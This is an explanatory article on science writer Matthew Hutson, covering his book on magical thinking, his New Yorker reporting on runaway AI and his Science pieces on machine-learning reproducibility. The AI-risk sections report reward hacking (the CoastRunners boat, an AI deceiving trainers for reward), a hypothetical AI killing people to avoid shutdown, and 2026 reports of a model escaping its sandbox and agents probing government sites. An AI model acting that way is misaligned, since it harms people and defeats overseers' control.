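# Matthew Hutson's reporting on runaway AI and the science of machine learning

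## Who is Matthew Hutson, and what does he write about?

Matthew Hutson (born 1978) is a freelance science writer in New York City who covers psychology and artificial intelligence (AI). He is a contributing writer at The New Yorker and has also written for Science, Nature, Wired, The Atlantic and Scientific American. His first book, *The 7 Laws of Magical Thinking* (2012), is a popular account of the psychology of superstition. His second, on the many forms of intelligence, is due in February 2027. In 2023 he wrote "Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?" for The New Yorker, about the possibility that people lose control of AI. Since 2018 he has also reported on how much of the published research on AI holds up.

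### Education and early career

Hutson earned a degree in cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought, from Brown University in 2000 and a master's in science writing from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2003, according to *Matthew Hutson*, his entry in ExpertFile's directory of speakers.

Hutson was already writing about AI in his 2003 MIT thesis, *Artificial intelligence and musical creativity*, a 48-page work advised by the physicist and novelist Alan Lightman. He asked whether computers could produce creative work, then or in the future. His main case was Experiments in Musical Intelligence, a program by David Cope of the University of California, Santa Cruz, that uses one composer's works to generate new pieces in the same style. Hutson asked composers what they thought of its music, examined its algorithms, and considered whether such algorithms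 resemble the way people think. He also talked to the experts behind Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, to test the idea that creativity is a kind of unconscious calculation.

Hutson concluded that computers cannot be creative, because they do not understand the meaning in what they do. In his view, even a program that wrote a sonata no listener could tell from Beethoven's would not be creative. His argument depends on what counts as understanding, which he discussed in terms of embodied cognition, the idea that thinking depends on having a body that acts in the world. He later returned to the subject in a Science News article about a laboratory trying to make AI explore new ideas by drawing on human intuition.

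Early in his career, Hutson wrote about physics and laboratory life for Fermilab, the American particle-physics laboratory, and produced material for younger readers at Sally Ride Science, an education company. He then spent four years as an editor at Psychology Today, according to Little Atoms (2012), a British talk show. As news editor there, he ran the health and personality sections and helped build a network of several hundred bloggers. He has since worked freelance, and *Matthew Hutson*, a profile by the Spanish foundation Fundación Bankinter, lists robotics and cybersecurity among his subjects.

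### The 7 Laws of Magical Thinking

Hutson's book is about beliefs that most educated people would disown and, he argues, hold anyway. He told Big Think, an online video outlet, that magical thinking means attributing mental properties to things that are not mental, or the reverse. Someone who thinks a storm has intentions is doing the first; someone who thinks a wish can move a ball is doing the second. The seven laws are the titles of the book's seven main chapters:

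1. "Objects carry essences": a thing keeps something of the people who owned or touched it.
2. "Symbols have power": acting on a likeness affects whatever it resembles.
3. "Actions have distant consequences": a ritual or a charm can change one's luck.
4. "The mind knows no bounds": thoughts can reach out and influence events.
5. "The soul lives on": death is not the end of a person.
6. "The world is alive": animals, objects and gods have minds like ours.
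7. "Everything happens for a reason": events follow a purpose or a destiny.

The second law is perhaps the easiest to see at work. *Why Everyone Believes in Magic (Even You)* (Live Science, 2012) describes an experiment in which psychologists measured how much people sweated while cutting up a photograph of a cherished childhood possession. The participants sweated even though the possession itself was unharmed. Hutson offered two explanations. The picture may call up the real object so strongly that harm to one feels like harm to the other. Or people may overextend a sound rule, that causes often resemble their effects, as when a red crayon draws a red line. The book also cites the sociologist James Henslin, who reported that gamblers throw dice harder when they want a high number. The dice are better evidence, because sweating over a photograph could be plain distress at a sad task, whereas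 a harder throw makes sense only if the gambler somehow expects more force to produce a higher number.

Hutson explains most of the laws as by-products of mental habits that helped our ancestors. A feeling that objects carry essences would have kept people away from a sick person's food or clothes before anybody knew about germs. The fourth law comes from how people judge causes. They conclude that A caused B if A happens first, the two are related in meaning, and no other cause is in sight. This reasoning works for a kick and a moving football but fails when A is only a thought. That may be why Princeton students in one study believed they had influenced the Super Bowl by watching it on television. Hutson cites the study in *In Defense of Superstition*, an essay published in The New York Times the same year as the book.

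Hutson draws on error management theory to explain the belief that events happen for a reason, and he summarised the theory on the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 261*. When two opposite mistakes are possible and one is far more harmful, it is better to make the less harmful one often. A walker who mistakes a bear for a boulder may be killed, while the opposite mistake wastes only a minute. A mind tuned to that difference will see other agents too often, including invisible ones such as gods or fate.

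This explains why such beliefs are common, but it does not show that they "keep us happy, healthy, and sane" today, as the book's subtitle claims. Hutson makes a separate argument for their benefits, based on control and meaning. He says that people who picture success in the hope of attracting it become more optimistic and confident, and that people who regard a goal as their calling treat setbacks as minor. Big Think's *Matthew Hutson* lists among his ideas that a useful perception of reality matters more than an accurate one. The longer version, in Big Think's *What is a Useful Perception of Reality*, adds that an accurate perception is often the useful one, so people should look for evidence against what they want to believe.

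The most concrete support for the idea that superstition can be useful came from a golf experiment. In 2010 the psychologist Lysann Damisch and two colleagues had German students attempt ten putts each. They told some students that the ball had so far turned out to be lucky, and the others that it was the ball everyone had used. The "lucky" group holed 65 percent of its putts and the control group 48 percent. Hutson used this result in his essay, writing that a lucky ball produced 35 percent more successful putts. The psychology blog Mind Hacks picked out that passage in *Works like magic* (2012).

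Calin-Jageman and Caldwell (2014) did not reproduce the result. In *Replication of the Superstition and Performance Study*, they repeated the experiment with 124 American students, with Damisch's help, and registered their plan before collecting data. The students who received the lucky ball reported feeling luckier, but they putted only 2 percent better than the controls, a difference well within chance. A second experiment, with 111 participants, made the suggestion of luck much stronger by using lucky balls with a green clover on them and having the experimenter exclaim over them. The difference was 2.5 percent, again within chance. The effect across both experiments was 0.05 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.82 in the six experiments by Damisch and her colleagues. FORRT's *Keep Your Fingers Crossed!*, an entry in a register of repeated studies, lists this as a failed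 replication.

Calin-Jageman and Caldwell did not rule the effect out. Damisch's group had found that lucky charms worked by raising people's confidence and persistence, so a charm might help only those who would otherwise perform below their ability. But they also pointed out that the four studies with the strongest designs found no effect, though two of these tested prayer and religious thoughts rather than luck and so are less direct evidence. Hutson could not have known this in 2012, but the replication removes the best quantitative evidence for useful superstition, leaving the claims about comfort and meaning, which are plausible but much harder to measure.

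Reviewers disagreed about the book. The reviewer in Publishers Weekly's *The 7 Laws of Magical Thinking* (2011) found it lucid and entertaining, and described Hutson as "not exactly a believer" but someone who sees the psychological and social value of belief. The reviewer in Kirkus Reviews' *The 7 Laws of Magical Thinking* called it "a breezy, middling work of pop psych" with an obvious thesis, and added that if nobody can escape magical thinking, the title might as well be "The 7 Laws of Thinking". The complaint about novelty is fair enough, since Hutson was collecting other people's research. The joke about the title is weaker, because Hutson's definition excludes a good deal of thinking. On the podcast he said that seeing other people as having thoughts and hopes is not necessarily magical, and that nobody could make sense of social life without it.

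### Reporting on artificial intelligence

Four terms recur in Hutson's articles on AI. Machine learning means building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. For example, a language model like the one behind ChatGPT learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next word. In *Are We Creating the Species That Will Replace Us?*, a 2023 WhoWhatWhy podcast about his New Yorker article, Hutson said that such a model learns to produce plausible text, whether or not it is true. This was a simplification even then, because developers were already training chatbots further on people's ratings of their answers. He also stressed that the patterns inside these models are so complicated that their makers do not know exactly how the models work.

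A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. A high score may mean less than it seems to. Hutson gives the example of chess, which people once considered a good measure of general intelligence, until it was mastered by computers that could do nothing else.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match people at most intellectual tasks. Researchers dispute the exact definition, and Hutson noted in the same interview that they had not agreed on a single test for it either. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with human goals and values.

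His main articles on these subjects fall into a fairly clear order:

- From 2018, in Science: reports on weak evidence in machine-learning research, including the problem of reproducibility, or whether other researchers can obtain a published result again.
- 6 November 2019, in Quanta Magazine: "Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence", about evolutionary algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions, and which solved some old problems by ignoring their stated goals.
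- 2023, in The New Yorker: "Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?"
- 2025, in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine: articles on AI that improves AI, on tests for AGI, and on rule-breaking by agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as code or a browser.

Hutson has also written many shorter pieces, often about a single new finding. Scientific American's index of his articles, *Matthew Hutson*, lists AI stories alongside psychology ones, with topics including tired adults who may learn languages as children do, a robot that learns tricks in simulation, and an ethics class that changed what students ate for weeks. Some of the AI pieces are about how models work internally, such as "How Does ChatGPT Think?", which covers researchers who try to reverse-engineer language models. Another describes how people could defeat a superhuman Go program by learning exploits that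 an adversarial AI had discovered. It complements the chess example because the Go program was weaker than its record suggested, even at the one thing it did well.

Hutson writes about this research as a reporter and has not claimed to speak as a specialist. He doubts that even specialists can understand the whole field. He told WhoWhatWhy that at an AI conference, you can ask someone with a doctorate in computer science to explain the nearest poster and find that they have no idea. His articles therefore depend on which researchers he talks to and what their evidence can show, and readers should judge them on that basis.

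### The book on intelligence

The Org's *Matthew Hutson*, an entry in a directory of company staff, describes him as working on a book about diverse intelligences for HarperCollins. Two booksellers' listings support this. Massive Bookshop lists Hutson's *Smarts*, subtitled "The Hidden Power of Multiple Intelligences", for 16 February 2027 from Mariner Books, a HarperCollins imprint. The German shop lesen.de gives the same date, a length of 272 pages, and HarperCollins as the publisher. Both listings carry the same promotional text, presumably from the publisher, so they are good evidence that the book is coming but little help in judging how well it argues its case.

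According to that text, Hutson covers human, animal, brainless, machine, group, alien and future intelligence, with slime mould among the examples, and contends that everyone and everything has its own set of mental skills that can thrive in the right niche. The publisher presents the question as urgent because AI is unsettling older ideas of what intelligence is. Hutson had made a similar point about mental skills in the WhoWhatWhy interview, where he suggested that ants are smarter than people in some ways, perhaps at collaborating or following pheromones, and that even an AI that most people would call AGI might always be worse than us at some things.

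## What does Hutson say about runaway AI, and can it be stopped?

The New Yorker published Hutson's "Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?" in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. The article is about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and escapes human control. This account is based on Hutson's WhoWhatWhy interview with Jeff Schechtman, not the article itself.

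In the interview, Hutson mixes his own opinions with other people's and seldom names the researchers he has in mind. He is clearly giving his own view when he says that he does not see AI development slowing down and that people have no single set of values for an AI to follow. He is more guarded about the singularity. He says that rapid progress has led "some people" to think it more likely and closer than before, but he allows that people might never build AGI.

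### AI that improves AI

Hutson gave two examples of how researchers were already using AI to improve AI in 2023. In meta-learning, an algorithm improves at learning, much as a student given good study advice will learn later subjects faster. In neural architecture search, an algorithm looks for better designs for neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most modern AI. A person would otherwise have to choose the design by hand.

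People still run the research in both cases, so Hutson's argument also depends on AGI, which would be as good as people at programming and could therefore program a better version of itself. That version could do the same, and progress might accelerate very quickly. This scenario is usually called "foom", though the transcript prints "boom". Hutson explained that the name comes from the comic-book sound effect for a superhero taking off.

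A feedback loop does not have to end in an explosion, however. If each round of improvement yields half the gain of the round before, because the easy discoveries come first, the total gain never exceeds twice the first. If each round yields more than the last, the total has no limit. Hutson said only that the loop "could" accelerate. He returned to the subject in 2025, when he wrote about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code.

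### Following the letter of an instruction

Hutson thinks an AI could do great harm without being smarter than people in every way. His simplest example is a household robot whose owner asks for coffee as quickly as possible. It might run through a wall or step on the cat, because nobody told it not to. The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about the same problem on a larger scale. Someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as it can, and it works out that human bodies contain atoms it could use. Hutson distinguishes these cases from one in which an AI forms goals of its own and kills people because they might shut it down.

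Hutson thinks greater intelligence makes the problem worse, because a smarter system is better at finding loopholes. It may exploit those loopholes even if it is also better at working out what people meant, because of what he calls the "dog treat problem". Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. Hutson compares the reward to a treat. The system learns to do whatever earns treats, so it could know exactly what its trainer wanted and still cheat or deceive the trainer to get a better score. He likens this to teaching to the test.

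The article's boat-racing example involved a real system, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners. Most people would think the goal of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but it awards points for hitting targets along the route and gives no direct credit for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect good racing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark.

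The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still 20 percent higher than human players', so anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that it raced better than people.

DeepMind (2020) explains the mistake in terms of reward shaping, which means giving an agent some rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns more easily. These extra rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that the designer gives every position a value and rewards only the change in value as the agent moves. A boat that circles back to where it started then gains nothing overall, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

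Clark and Amodei suggested other remedies. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race, or people could rate its attempts during training. It could also play many similar games and infer what a race is usually for. They warned that this last method might go wrong too, because an agent that had played many games with a small penalty for driving off the road might conclude that leaving the road is never serious, even in games where the stakes are higher.

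The boat is good evidence that an AI can exploit a loophole its developers missed, even without great intelligence. It is much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction. For the paperclip story to come true, an AI would also need the power to overcome human resistance, and an agent in a video game cannot show how it would get that power.

### "Whose values?"

Alignment is meant to prevent such failures, but when people talk about human values, Hutson always asks, "Whose values?" People disagree, for example, about how much freedom to give up for safety. Even a group that agreed on everything would struggle to write its values down. Hutson's example is science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which include a ban on harming people. The ban is little use until someone defines harm, since a surgical robot has to cut its patients. Each clarification raises new cases,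 so Hutson thinks a complete list of rules would be infinite.

Developers can avoid writing the list by training a system on people's ratings, as OpenAI proposed for the boat. But a system that learns to earn good ratings may have the dog treat problem again.

Hutson also pointed to failures already present in 2023, such as language models that produced false or discriminatory statements and facial recognition that worked less well for some groups. He concluded that getting AI to behave in ways everyone agrees are good is "an impossible task". This is probably right, but it sets a very high standard. People also disagree about how other people should behave, yet laws work tolerably well. And people can agree that AI should not turn humans into paperclips without settling the argument between freedom and safety. Disagreement about values is a bigger obstacle for the everyday uses of AI than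 for preventing the worst outcomes.

### Why stopping is hard

Hutson thinks preventing the singularity is technically "probably easy", because people could just stop using computers. He does not expect them to. Companies make money from AI and could make trillions more, for instance by inventing medicines or trading in markets. Governments do not want to fall behind other countries. Researchers are curious about what they can do next, and their grants, tenure and reputations depend on doing it. AI also improves healthcare, science and entertainment, so it is hard to find people who want to shut it all down.

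Even people who would like to stop face a coordination problem, because nobody wants to stop alone. Hutson said that one country will not pause if it knows others might carry on and "dominate the world with their AI". He doubted that treaties would be enough, because someone in a bedroom could still create a self-improving AI that escapes. That seems a lesser worry for now, since training the most capable models takes vast amounts of computing power, and the large data centres that supply it are easier to find than a person working at home.

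Schechtman also raised the idea, which he attributed to some of the people in the article, that AI could be the next stage of evolution. Hutson called this "one way to look at it". He said an AI that could maintain and reproduce itself would fit many definitions of life, and that it might drive humans extinct on purpose or as a side effect of its own development. Humans would then be obsolete "in a sense", though he hesitated to apply that word to something that might have inherent value. Anyone who welcomes AI as a successor has less reason to want it stopped, which makes general agreement even harder.

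### Robin Hanson's objection

The article also included the views of a sceptic, the economist Robin Hanson. According to a summary by George Mason University, where he teaches, Hanson said that people worry too much about the singularity and that an AI would not be able "to push a button and destroy the universe".

Hanson made the full argument in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), where he considered a scenario in which a single project's AI grows rapidly in power while its goals change radically. He put the probability of this at "much less than one percent", because it requires several rare things to happen together. Technologies seldom advance in great leaps, improve all kinds of abilities at once, or stay secret within one project for long. He also doubted that capable AIs naturally turn into agents, and thought that owners who heavily tested and monitored a very profitable AI would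 notice if its values changed.

Hanson does expect enormous change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast, though its writer sides with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, and Hanson thinks that at some point in the next few centuries it is likely to go through a transition of roughly a decade, after which it may double every few months or faster. But he notes that single innovations are typically tiny compared with the whole economy. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks AI risk gets far too much attention from people who think seriously about the future.

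A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* sharply disputed his claim about monitoring. The commenter, who had written a lot of software, said that it is full of bugs and that companies fix them only when they can measure the effect on revenue. A misaligned superintelligence, the commenter argued, would have no reason to reduce revenue before its takeover had succeeded. The commenter agreed that a rapid gain in capability is a key part of the danger. If AI improves gradually, people have a better chance of seeing its failures while they can still correct them.

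A participant in another online discussion, *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, described the dispute as one between outside and inside views. Hanson takes the outside view, asking how often similar things have happened before, while his opponents take the inside view and reason from how a self-improving AI would work. The outside view is a sensible place to start, but it depends on how the rare conditions are related. If there were three independent conditions, each with a one-in-five chance, the chance of all three would be 0.8 percent. But they may not be independent. An AI that could do AI research would be broadly useful and could also cause a great leap, so meeting one condition might also mean meeting another.

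Events since 2023 have supported Hanson on one point. OpenAI and Anthropic have developed highly capable models side by side, and neither has secretly pulled far ahead of the other. His doubt about agents matters less now because companies build agents deliberately, whether or not AI would become agentic on its own.

### The pauses of 2026

Two pauses in training at OpenAI in 2026 tested Hutson's claim about coordination. The first came in August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave another reason: preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the level of hacking ability the company classes as "Critical".

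In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that consensus might be difficult. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI paused training again later that month, after its agents had probed government sites in unexpected ways. By late October, OpenAI had announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that frontier training was resuming.

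These pauses count against the strongest version of Hutson's claim, since OpenAI, a leading company, stopped without waiting for an agreement. But they were short, and the company's own incidents prompted them. OpenAI later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It is hard to judge how much the pause hurt its competitive position. Siddiqui reported that the company was so short of computing power that month that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Training less may therefore have had other advantages.

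### A shared limit on capability

OpenAI tried to address the coordination problem in November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI, with perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower scores are better. It is the exponential of the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores. He said this helped competitors see where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

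Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't.

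Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's equivalent figures and offered to collaborate, but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on this measure.

Perplexity measures the results of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, but not of the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which did about equally well on pretraining but had overall capability scores of 127 and 149. A third, GPT-4.5, did better than o3 on pretraining but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. A limit based on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining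 results hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of that period's progress.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* quantifies the problem using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If this also held for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

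The second drawback Kaplan raised was that companies could cheat. According to 凤凰网, he thinks they could very easily make a model's perplexity worse without making the model any weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to words containing a Z. To catch such cheating, they would rely on auditors who read the training code and data. Companies under such a limit would be like the boat in CoastRunners, with a number to satisfy and an easier way to satisfy it than the one intended.

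The third drawback was that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, the kind of training used on the boat. Kaplan considers it riskier than pretraining. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is the most relevant to Hutson's feedback loop. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training of existing models could already produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter AI despite the limit.

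They still support the proposal, because companies could start with an imperfect standard and improve it. They also warn that companies would keep finding better training methods under the limit, and could catch up quickly if someone lifted or broke it. By early December, two fierce competitors had published sensitive data and were discussing a common measure, which is more cooperation than Hutson's account would lead readers to expect. The competitors had not agreed on a limit or on who would enforce it.

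Hutson was mainly talking about countries, and there the evidence favours him. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Within days Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Even if every American company accepted a limit, the fear Hutson described in 2023, that another country would carry on, would still give each of them a reason to break it.

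## What did Hutson's reporting find wrong with machine-learning research?

Readers of a machine-learning paper usually have only the score, so they can't spot a misleading one as easily as someone watching the CoastRunners boat could. Hutson wrote three articles for Science about why researchers should be careful with such numbers. The February 2018 article was about results that other teams could not reproduce, the May 2018 article was about methods that worked for reasons nobody understood, and the May 2020 article was about improvements that disappeared in a fair comparison.

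### Results that others could not repeat

In Science's *Artificial intelligence faces reproducibility crisis* (2018), Hutson blamed the problem on unpublished code and results that were sensitive to training conditions. The article came out a week after the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence discussed the subject at its meeting in New Orleans. One of his examples was a team at the University of Montreal that spent two months failing to match a published result. According to Futurism's *The specter of replication*, a student there told him that researchers can get "really, really lucky and have one run with a really good number", and usually report that number.

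Luck affects a neural network's score because training usually starts from random values, so two runs of the same program can end with different scores. Suppose a method averages 80 percent accuracy and its runs vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then score about 81.5 percent on average. A team that reports only its best run will seem to have beaten a team that used an identical method but reported its average.

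Many published improvements are no bigger than that. Gundersen, a Norwegian computer scientist, warned in an essay for the AAAI's online magazine that a gain of 0.5 to 1.5 percent is a small effect, and that small effects are more likely to be false. He also listed other things that can change a result, including hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, such as how far the network adjusts itself after each mistake. The computer also matters. One group got a program to give the same result every time on one machine, but got completely different results on another.

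Other researchers can allow for all this only if a paper records what its authors did. Gundersen and Kjensmo's *State of the Art* (2018) checked 400 papers from two leading AI conferences, held between 2013 and 2016. The 325 that reported experiments documented on average about a quarter of the items on the study's checklist, which included the data, code, hardware and hypothesis, and none documented every item. About half shared their data, but according to Gundersen's essay, only 8 percent published their code.

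Gundersen and Kjensmo counted some items only if a paper mentioned them explicitly, so a paper that tested an obvious hypothesis without calling it one could lose credit. Their survey is strong evidence of poor documentation, but because they did not rerun any experiments, it cannot show how many of the results were wrong.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) set out to rerun experiments from 30 highly cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight because they could not get the data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the others. They reproduced six fully and five partly. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared code and data (86 percent), but only five of the fifteen that shared data alone (33 percent). These samples are small, and many of the attempts ran out of time.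 Messy or incomplete code mattered little as long as it was available, but poorly described data often made a result impossible to repeat.

Conferences have since made sharing more common. In 2018 the International Conference on Learning Representations ran a challenge in which participants tried to reproduce papers under review. Afterwards, 30 percent were more convinced that the field had a reproducibility crisis, and 8 percent were less convinced. Two other conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, introduced a voluntary checklist, and Gundersen reports that the share of submissions with code rose to around 75 percent. He had surveyed different conferences, so that figure is not directly comparable with the 8 percent he found, but the gap is too wide for this difference to explain all of it.

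The problem now seems worse among scientists who use machine learning as a tool. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor counted about 650 papers in 30 fields that were affected by leakage, in which information from the test gets into the training data. Some political scientists, for example, seemed to predict civil wars with well over 90 percent accuracy, but leakage turned out to be the reason. Narayanan and Kapoor think people who develop machine-learning methods have done better, partly because they have long competed on shared tasks and partly because of the reproducibility challenges.

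Open code helps less with the most capable commercial models. Outsiders can ask such a model the same questions again, but they cannot rebuild it without its training data and a great deal of computing power.

### The charge of alchemy

A result may be repeatable even though nobody understands it. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, made this complaint in December 2017 at NeurIPS (then called NIPS), where he had won a test-of-time award. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he granted that alchemy had worked to a degree, since alchemists discovered medicines and ways of making glass. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi did not want healthcare and public debate to depend on systems built on that kind of knowledge.

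Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day that the comparison was "insulting" and wrong. He said that engineers had almost always built things before anyone could explain them in theory. He also thought the attitude was dangerous, because similar doubts had led researchers to ignore neural networks in the 1980s, even though they already worked.

In *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, Hutson (2018) covered the dispute over Rahimi's complaint that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and have no rigorous way to choose between designs. Rahimi and several collaborators had already presented a paper with examples of the problem and proposals for more rigour. Hutson distinguished this problem from irreproducibility and from the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining how an AI reached a particular conclusion.

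A bank that trains a network to predict which borrowers will repay could have any of these problems. If another team follows the bank's published description and gets much lower accuracy, the result is not reproducible. If the team gets the same accuracy but nobody can say why the network needs twelve layers and fails with ten, the problem is alchemy. If the bank cannot tell a rejected applicant what counted against her, the network is a black box. Publishing the code would solve only the first problem. Synced reported Rahimi's complaint as one about black boxes and missed his criticism of how researchers choose their methods.

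Rahimi softened his tone within hours of LeCun's reply and said the rigour he wanted was "simple experiments, simple theorems". One simple experiment is an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system, train it again and see what changes. If a system with five new features keeps its whole advantage after losing four of them, its inventors know which one matters. Without this test, other teams may copy all five for years.

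LeCun liked the idea of simple theorems but doubted there would be many for neural networks, just as there is no neat general solution for the motion of three bodies under gravity. AI has since improved enormously without a full theory of why it works, which mostly supports his view. But simple experiments have also helped researchers find scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls predictably as its size, training data and computing power grow together. These laws do not explain why large networks learn so well, but they give developers a better basis than trial and error for choosing a model's size, which is part of what Rahimi was asking for.

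### Gains that vanished in a fair comparison

Hutson's May 2020 article was about baselines, the existing methods that a new one has to beat. Researchers can make a new method look better by improving it or by comparing it with a weak baseline. They can easily do the second by accident, since they naturally spend more time tuning the hyperparameters of their own method than those of somebody else's.

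One of the article's examples came from recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 deep-learning methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, once properly tuned, often outperformed six of the seven, and the other did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

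One of the six was Collaborative Memory Networks (CMN), presented in 2018. Its inventors reported that it beat every baseline on every measure. The baselines included ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen. In the simplest case, it measures the similarity of two items as

*s* = *c* / (√(*a* × *b*) + *h*),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of people who chose each item, *c* is the number who chose both, and *h* is a "shrink term" that the researcher sets.

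Suppose one person chose two obscure books that nobody else has read. When *h* is zero, their similarity is 1 / (1 + 0) = 1, the highest possible. Two popular books with 100 readers each, 80 of them shared, score only 80 / 100 = 0.8, so one person's coincidental choice outweighs the habits of 80 people. Raising *h* to 10 lowers the obscure pair's score to 0.09 and the popular pair's only to 0.73, which is far more sensible.

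CMN's inventors used ItemKNN without the shrink term and did not report how they tuned their baselines. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues restored the term and tried 35 combinations of settings for each simple method. They ran CMN with the settings its inventors had found best. For each user, the test hides one item the user chose, and the table gives the percentage of users for whom the hidden item appeared among a method's top five suggestions. CiteULike-a, Pinterest and Epinions are the three datasets from the original CMN paper.

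| Method | CiteULike-a | Pinterest | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items, the same for everyone | 18.0 | 16.7 | 54.3 |
| ItemKNN, tuned | 81.2 | 69.7 | 38.2 |
| RP³β, a simple graph method, tuned | 82.3 | 70.2 | 35.1 |
| CMN | 80.7 | 68.7 | 42.0 |

CMN performed about as well as simpler methods on the first two datasets. It had appeared better because it was compared with weak competing methods. On Epinions, it beat the tuned methods but did much worse than a list of the most popular items, which its inventors had not included in their comparison. A few items dominate that dataset, so a system can do well there without learning much about anyone's taste.

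A weak baseline can also mislead later researchers. If the next team compares its network only with CMN, it may announce a further advance with a network that still does worse than a tuned ItemKNN. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the study and found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

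### Pruning and other cases

Hutson's article also covered pruning, which makes a neural network smaller and reduces the computing power needed to run it. A network contains many numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. In the usual procedure, researchers train the network fully, score each parameter (often just by its size, ignoring the sign), and set those with the lowest scores to zero. This lowers accuracy somewhat, so they train the remaining parameters a little more, and may repeat the process several times.

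In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) tried to find out which pruning method works best by comparing results from 81 papers. They could not, because the papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network design, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with just one. Some researchers had unknowingly reinvented techniques from the late 1980s.

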